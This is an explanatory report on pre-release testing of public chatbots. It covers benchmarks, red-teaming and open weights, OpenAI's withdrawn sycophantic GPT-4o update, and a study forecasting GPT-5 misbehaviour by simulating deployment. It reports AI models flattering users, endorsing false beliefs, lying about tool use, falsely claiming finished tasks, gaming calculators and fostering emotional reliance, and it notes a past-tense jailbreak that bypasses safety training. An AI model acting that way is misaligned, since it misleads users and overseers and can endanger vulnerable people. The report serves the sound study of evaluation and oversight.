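# Are public chatbots tested in a laboratory before release, and what do open-source components change?

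## What a laboratory test is and how a chatbot reaches the public

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to produce new text. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, which include these chatbots, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The companies that make chatbots test them before release, but people disagree about whether those tests amount to a laboratory stage.

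In this report, a laboratory stage is a period of testing before public release in which the harm from failures stays contained and the results can stop the release. Pre-deployment evaluation is a broader term for any test run before offering a model or chatbot to users. A company can do extensive pre-deployment evaluation without a laboratory stage, for instance if it publishes its scores and then releases the chatbot regardless of them.

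*LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025), a paper on the ethics of trying out language models on the public, contrasts controlled laboratory study with research under real-world conditions. Laboratory researchers isolate variables and keep the surroundings simple, while real-world researchers give up much of that control to keep the setting natural. Control limits the harm from failures, but it also removes the users, odd requests and connected software that cause many failures. A laboratory stage for chatbots therefore needs both containment and realism, which conflict with each other.

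Many chatbots also contain open components, which are parts that the chatbot's makers did not write and that anyone may download. Some are open-source software libraries, and others are open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. The original developer can test a component only before other people change it, and cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

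### The parts of a chatbot

Developers produce a model's weights by training it, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A chatbot consists of more than weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

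Several layers surround the weights in a typical product. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each conversation. Filters are separate programs that screen the user's message or the model's answer and block harmful content. Memory carries information from one conversation to the next, and tools let the model search the web or run code. Software libraries do routine jobs such as storing conversations and passing messages between programs. All of this runs on servers, where the operator can log or limit use, or close an account.

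A fault or a safeguard can be in any of these layers. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, lists safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters as separate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' safety plans, gave xAI 25% for how precisely it defined its deployment measures, partly because the company had not linked its prompts and filters to specific levels of risk.

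Testing the model alone therefore does not test the product. It can overstate the risk, because a filter may block an answer that the model would give, or understate it, because a web tool may let the product do things that no text-only test could reveal. Yet *Safe for Whom* (2025) points out that most safety evaluations use isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or the user. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, also has a safety chapter that applies to models and not to systems. The chapter's recitals, in the text at Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, nonetheless call on developers to consider the system architecture and surrounding software as far as they can foresee them, because these affect whether safeguards work.

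Even specialists can find it hard to tell which layers a safety claim covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The published safety case did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. It concerned use inside the company, but did not fully describe which teams would use the model or for what.

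### From training to general availability

The path to release usually starts with training, though the steps overlap and their order varies between developers. Developers first collect and clean data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and they alternate this work with tests until the model meets their specification. This process catches gross faults early, but it also makes the final scores weaker evidence, because adjusting a model until it passes a test partly fits the model to that test.

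Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. They are good for comparing a new version with the last one on known tasks, and most are public, so outsiders can repeat the measurement, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes. They miss any failure that their questions don't cover. Scores can also be too high because the questions were in the training data.

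In red-teaming, people or automated programs play the attacker and try to make the system misbehave. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may mean only that the testers lacked time or skill. For the most serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons, developers add uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that all these methods can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also reports that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

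Some developers then bring in outside testers, who may notice what the company's own staff overlooked or had little reason to look for. What these testers can find depends on their access, and the developer decides which version they receive and for how long. The system card is the document in which a developer reports tests and known risks at release. If it is specific enough, other people can compare the developer's claims with what happens later. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that such reporting identify the users and settings that the tests represented poorly, and where the link between a score and real consequences is uncertain.

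An A/B test gives some real users the new version while others keep the old one. It is often the first time the new version receives unscripted requests, and it can reveal changes in how people rate or use the product. It is much worse at revealing harm that users enjoy or do not notice. For the people who receive the new version, the test is already a release and exposes them to any faults.

Public use exposes rare faults in a chatbot because it involves so many conversations. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing such an answer, while ten million conversations with the public would produce about ten. Developers can't plausibly run enough tests to make up that difference, so testing should include monitoring after release.

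Developers update chatbots after release, and each update creates a product that the earlier tests did not cover. Benchmarks may miss problems that an update introduces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

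### Construct validity and external validity

A test can mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Such a test lacks construct validity, the extent to which a score supports claims about what the testers set out to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A score can misrepresent ability if the task is a poor test of the phenomenon or the metric is a poor measure of performance on the task.

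One way to test a chatbot's harmlessness is to count how often it refuses dangerous requests. Researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. A chatbot might therefore score perfectly by refusing every bluntly worded request in the test, even though the test has measured only its recognition of certain phrasings.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that this kind of weakness was common. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among the articles that defined their phenomenon, nearly half dealt with a concept whose definition is contested, such as harmlessness. The review covers academic conference papers up to 2024, so it is only indirect evidence about the private tests that companies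 run now.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test, for other people, settings and tasks. In a medical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Good scores did not prevent such responses in real use, though the finding does not show how frequent they were.

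This problem is harder for a chatbot than for a program that classifies X-rays, because what a person types next depends on the chatbot's last answer, the interface and the task. Past conversations therefore cannot establish what future ones will contain, and an average score over test questions may have no clear meaning for real use, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues. It recommends that regulators require a statement of the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions for which the evidence holds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar position based on experimental method, treating a single study as information about one specific configuration.

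### Six questions for each case

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found no standards for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations and proposed four aims for them: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The list below was compiled for this report, with external validity and reproducibility taken from their proposal and the rest from work on containment, safety cases, release thresholds and open weights.

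1. Were failures contained? For a chatbot that only writes text, containment can mean that no member of the public receives the answers. For one with tools it also requires sandboxing, which restricts what the system can do to the outside world, for example by preventing it from posting online.

2. Was the tested version the released one? This covers the system prompt, filters and tools as well as the weights. The question comes from the work on stated boundaries and from the review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

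3. Did conditions resemble real use? The EU Code calls for tests that match the model's expected use context, including its tools, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds a check for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

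4. Could a result fixed in advance stop the release? A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the scores can always pass. Under the EU Code, developers confirm a framework containing their criteria for acceptable risk at least two weeks before they place a model on the market, although they write those criteria themselves. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, in version 1.1, ruled out release for any model at its "high" risk level.

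5. Could an outsider check? Reproducible tests help, as does access to the model itself. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomes the Code's requirement of external evaluations for some models. The European Commission's power to request information and access to models dates from August 2, 2026, on the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

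6. Could the release be undone? Withdrawal limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. How much of it is possible depends on the kind of access that the developer has given.

### From hosted access to open weights

The table shows the range of access to models. Its levels and examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The last column follows Zhang, who says control is lost when the weights become public. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model.

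| Level of access | What people outside the company can do | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing (Google's Flamingo) | There is no public access to withdraw |
| Hosted application | Use the model through a particular application (Midjourney v7) | Yes |
| API | Build the model into their own software (Claude 4) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their needs (GPT-5) | Yes |
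| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | No |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study how the developer trained it (BLOOM) | No |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | No |

The developer of a hosted model can tighten a filter for everyone in one step, watch for abuse or shut the service down, but can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, can delete a listing, which deters casual users, but people who have saved the files still have them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as a one-way step, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot withdraw an open one. Its writers, who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which develops large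 models, are not opponents of openness.

The loss of control also has benefits, because outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more closely than a hosted one, run it without sending private data to another company and adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. But fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards, as Tse and colleagues note. The original tests may therefore no longer hold for a derivative (a model made by altering a released one), so it needs tests of its own.

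People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. A fully open-source AI release includes the training data and code, under a licence that lets others freely use and change them. Most open-weight releases leave out the data and training code, and some, including Meta's Llama models, carry restrictive licences. Without the data and training code, outsiders can test how a model behaves but cannot trace how training produced that behaviour.

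Open-source software differs from open weights because it consists of instructions that programmers can read. They can often trace a fault to particular lines and correct them, whereas nobody can read through billions of weights in that way. For both software libraries and open weights, a corrected version protects only the products whose makers install it. A hosted chatbot with closed weights can still use open-source libraries.

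## The GPT-4o update that passed its checks and was withdrawn

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had checked it in several ways, with mostly good results. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the checks and the decision to launch in unusual detail. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, likened OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

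Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy in an AI model, roughly, as seeking people's approval at the expense of everything else. Some of the results were merely silly. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. But the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

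### How the training changed

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each involving new post-training. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

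The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that seem harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If one change gives approval 20% of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. If a second change of the same size raises that share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60. Testing each change separately would miss the problem, because either one alone leaves the frank answer ahead.

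### What each check showed

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI chose the version known internally as HH.

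| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed datasets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | OpenAI reported nothing that blocked the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
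| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small share of users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

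Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a suitable test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI hadn't looked for sycophancy in the update, so the case is weak evidence that laboratory tests cannot find this kind of fault.

Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers identified the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. If so, OpenAI had people who could recognise the fault but no procedure for giving their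 judgement weight in the release decision.

Some testers had a bad feeling about the update despite its good scores, and managers had to decide whether to hold it back for that reason. They launched it, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on such a test. The expert testers were valuable because they could object to answers that most users enjoyed.

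### The rollback

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users soon complained in public about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

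OpenAI could recover this fast because it hosts the model. But the restored version, a March update known internally as GG, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI described it as "more balanced", though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

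Warnings about ChatGPT's behaviour had reached OpenAI in March, before HH existed, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The public noticed HH's flattery within days because it was obvious and annoying, but users who found it comforting had less reason to complain.

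### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over behavioural faults, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised better release notes, a choice of default personalities and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model early.

OpenAI introduced the choice of personalities within months, with options such as "candid" and "quirky". There is also good evidence that it reduced the fault itself. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could not identify harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute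 of Technology (MIT) also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

There is less evidence about the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the withdrawal OpenAI saw an urgent need for sycophancy tests and had to speed up work already under way. *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* describes an update whose release notes, in TechRound's reading, conceded that criticism of the flattery had merit. This is one example from a business site, so it does not show that OpenAI now explains every update properly.

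The promise to let a model's behaviour block its launch matters most for a laboratory stage, and is the hardest for outsiders to check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not describe OpenAI stopping any launch between May and November 2025 because testers disliked a model's personality, and they do not mention an alpha phase. OpenAI could have done either without making it public.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The number of people who come back each day is close to the measure on which HH had done well, although a company can try to raise it without making its chatbot sycophantic.

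### Days of testing instead of months

Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the accounts of eight people, who said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days for their evaluations. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The Financial Times report concerned new models such as o3 and tests for severe misuse, so it is not evidence of how long OpenAI spent testing the April update.

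OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and score, because thousands of them may take only hours. It is less convincing for red-teaming, in which people need time to find weaknesses nobody has described before. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* recounts that one person told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. Testers with only a few days could not have found them.

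Two further criticisms concerned which models OpenAI tested. The company had said it would fine-tune models to see how much they could help with misuse such as making biological weapons, but according to the Financial Times, it had done so only with older, less capable models. It also sometimes tested checkpoints, which are versions saved before training has finished. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

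OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* confirms the practice for one model. OpenAI did the red-teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants on a "near-final" checkpoint, and ran all the other evaluations on the released version. The two versions shared a base model and differed by small post-training improvements, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

The GPT-4o update is a reason to doubt that judgement, because it too consisted of new post-training and OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle. The changes to o3-mini may have been much smaller, though, and post-training probably changes a model's knowledge of biology less than its manner. Still, a company that tests a checkpoint should repeat at least some of the tests on the final version, especially those that depend on how the model responds to people.

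### Claims in court about the original GPT-4o

Several lawsuits concern how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its first release in May 2024, almost a year before the sycophantic update. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would address whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version to market. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the parents request a jury trial on claims that include defective design and failure to warn.

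A later complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and that the company compressed months of safety testing into a single week. It quotes an employee as saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Windows Central attributes an almost identical remark to an unnamed source in a 2024 press report, so the complaint is probably repeating that report rather than adding a second witness.

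OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case. It argues that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam Raine's misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination brings suits from different counties before one court but does not decide whether their claims are true. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that in late 2026 the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

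Eight US states filed their own suits on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are not eight separate investigations.

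The single week of testing remains an allegation. If the plaintiffs prove it, they will have strong evidence that OpenAI prioritised its launch date over testing. They would still have to show that longer testing would have exposed the behaviour they blame for the deaths. The checks in April 2025 missed sycophancy because they measured other things, and more weeks of the same checks might have missed it too.

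### The case for learning from public use

OpenAI follows a strategy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems early and in steps, watches how people use them and applies the lessons to the next version. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" and asked users for feedback. Tech Justice Law Project, in its summary of another GPT-4o case, objects to the whole strategy of "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens".

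Altman defended the approach on Twitter in early 2023, writing that showing people these tools while they were "still somewhat broken" was critical to getting enough input to improve them. *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs* (Mims, 2023) discusses this argument alongside the launch of Microsoft's new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. More than a million people in 169 countries gained access within two weeks. Some found that the chatbot became hostile in long conversations, so Microsoft limited conversations to six questions.

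A small trial can miss rare harms to users, just as a short run of test conversations can miss rare faults. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A month-long study that OpenAI ran with MIT had 981 participants. At the estimated rate, there would be about an even chance that nobody in a random group of that size showed such signs. One or two cases would not be enough to show whether the chatbot had contributed.

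When and for how long a chatbot is tested matter as much as how many people test it. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, and people find new uses for a chatbot as they get used to it. OpenAI said it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the April update. A test that represented real use well in 2024 might therefore have been out of date by 2025.

The philosophical basis for releasing early is the Collingridge dilemma, which Mollen discusses. People can shape a technology most easily when it is new, but they know least about its social effects then. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is much harder to change. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that a small, closely monitored release of any new technology can reveal problems while they are still easy to correct. He accepts that such a release may cause harm that would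 not otherwise have happened, but expects the harm to be smaller than after an unmonitored launch to everyone.

I think this is the best defence of iterative deployment, but it holds only if the early steps are small and someone is watching for the right problems.

The April update met neither condition. OpenAI expanded it from a small A/B test to all its users in two days, and the test recorded whether people liked the answers. Once everyone had the update, users could explain in their own words what was wrong with it. A few thousand volunteers who could write to the developers might have done the same.

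Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer public testing. Conversations with users provide training data that competitors would have to buy, and Mims notes that being first to market gave Microsoft and OpenAI a large lead in collecting it. This is a reason not to leave the size and speed of each step entirely to the company, though it doesn't refute the argument for early release.

### Society as a laboratory

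Scholars described new technology as an experiment on the public long before chatbots. Martin and Schinzinger wrote about social experiments in 1983, and Krohn and Weyer wrote about society as a laboratory in 1994. They argued that nobody can know all the effects of a new technology in advance, so society should treat its introduction as uncertain and make sure to learn from it.

Mollen notes two criticisms of this idea. The philosopher Martin Peterson considers the comparison with experiments essentially irrelevant. Others, including Karvonen and van Heur, object that it stretches the word "experiment" too far to be useful for analysis. The second criticism applies to chatbots, because if every release is an experiment, the word cannot distinguish a cautious trial from a reckless launch. OpenAI's A/B test was an experiment in the ordinary sense, with a comparison group and chosen measures.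 The full release had no comparison group, and the company had not decided beforehand what result would end it.

Mollen sets that debate aside and considers only real-world research on AI systems. Most of his examples are limited trials, such as New York City schools testing language models for lesson planning. He accepts that such trials produce knowledge no laboratory can, including how well a model suits a particular institution and what social effects emerge. He judges the trials against four principles of research ethics. He published his paper before the April update, but the principles readily apply to that update.

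### What a rollback can and cannot repair

The first principle is non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harming people. Mollen argues that researchers in open settings may be unable to tell whom they have harmed, and so cannot compensate them. He also doubts that early warnings lead to real repairs. Engineers can redesign a faulty part of a toaster, but they cannot easily correct a language model after a single incident and may only be able to recall it.

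OpenAI's rollback partly answers the second point. It ended most of the exposure within days, and the company later trained a less sycophantic model, GPT-5. The rollback does not address the first point, because OpenAI was not looking for users in distress and had little means of finding those the update had affected. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar objection in 2023. She compared public testing of chatbots to putting a possible carcinogen in drinking water, where stopping later does not cure the people who already have cancer.

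No one knows how much lasting harm the April update caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases were not limited to the few days when HH was in use, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it.

Beneficence requires research to do some good for society. Mollen worries that private companies increasingly decide what anyone learns about AI, and that they favour questions with commercial value. OpenAI's choice of measures in April fits this concern, and rolling back the update did not change who chooses the questions. But OpenAI's study with MIT is a counterexample, since it examined users' emotional well-being and found, inconveniently for the company, that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes.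 Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

Respect for autonomy means that people should know about the research and be able to refuse. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little information in its release notes. Users could not decline a change they didn't know about, and withdrawing it afterwards did not give them that choice. An opt-in alpha phase would give the choice to at least the people who tried the model first.

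The last principle, distributive justice, concerns who bears the risks and who benefits. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that constant validation is especially dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. A conventional study could exclude these people or give them extra protection. OpenAI could do neither when it released the update to everyone, because it did not know who they were. Later users got a safer model because of what OpenAI learned from the harm to earlier users.

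University researchers who study people usually need approval from an ethics board, but companies that test products on their users often do not. Mollen proposes binding rules and better ethical training for developers, and warns that people have little protection when a company neglects voluntary measures. OpenAI's promises after the rollback were voluntary, and outsiders still have no reliable way to check whether a tester's doubts can now stop a launch.

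## How well tests predicted the behaviour of GPT-5 models in public use

OpenAI's checks had rated the GPT-4o update well, but within days the public response showed that the ratings were misleading. That one failure doesn't show how often tests mislead. To find out, a developer has to predict a model's behaviour before release and then count how often that behaviour occurs in public use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) attempted this for the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. All eleven authors are from OpenAI.

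Deployment simulation replays real conversations that people had with an older model and has the unreleased model write the next reply. No user receives that reply, so a bad one harms nobody. The test is also quite realistic, because the requests come from people who were using ChatGPT for their own purposes.

### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers pick messages at random from recent conversations between users and the older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. Software has already removed account details and other identifying information.
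2. The candidate model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model acts as grader and marks every reply against written criteria for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it marks as bad is the forecast. The researchers then freeze the criteria and the forecasts.
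5. After release, the researchers apply the same criteria to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

For instance, if the grader finds 25 hateful replies among 100,000 replayed ones, the forecast for public use is also 25 per 100,000. The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates.

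Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task.

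For comparison, the researchers made two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which are built from difficult prompts: real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. OpenAI publishes the scores in its system cards and uses them in launch decisions. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers made forecasts before seeing the results. For the earlier models, they applied the method after the results were known. This is a weaker test because people who already know a result can adjust a method, even unintentionally, until it gives the right answer.

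### Direction and size

The most quoted result is how well the tests predicted whether a misbehaviour became more or less common from one model to the next. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 54%. These percentages cover only forbidden content, because OpenAI had no difficult prompts for the other categories. Across all tracked categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least that size.

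Across three releases, the simulation predicted 12 of 13 cases correctly (92%) and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the five cases that make up the difference concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the difficult extremism prompts, so that test had become too easy to register any change, although the rate in public use moved between roughly 0.1 and 5 per 100,000 replies. Without extremism, the simulation would have been correct in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

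A developer does not know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable changes, large and small, the simulation gave correct predictions for 20 and the difficult prompts for 16.

The simulation can also predict how common a misbehaviour will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the series was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse. The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

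| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A forecast that assumed no change would have given only a third of the actual rate.

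The emotional reliance category covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, and it is the closest to the harm that people feared from the GPT-4o update. The simulation predicted that the rate of these replies would fall slightly, but in public use it rose to two and a half times its previous level. Even a test built from real conversations could therefore miss a worsening in how the chatbot treated people attached to it.

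The simulation predicted better than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the count later observed. If a forecast gives the rate as *p* and the grader then finds *K* bad replies among *N*, the score is −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*, and lower is better. The same proportional error raises this score more for a common misbehaviour than for a rare one. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

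Assuming no change predicts well when rates change little. Nine of the 20 rates moved by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those the simulation was mostly less accurate than assuming no change. For eight of the 11 that moved further, the simulation came closer to the true rate. Warnings of large changes are more useful to a developer, so the overall average somewhat understates the method's value.

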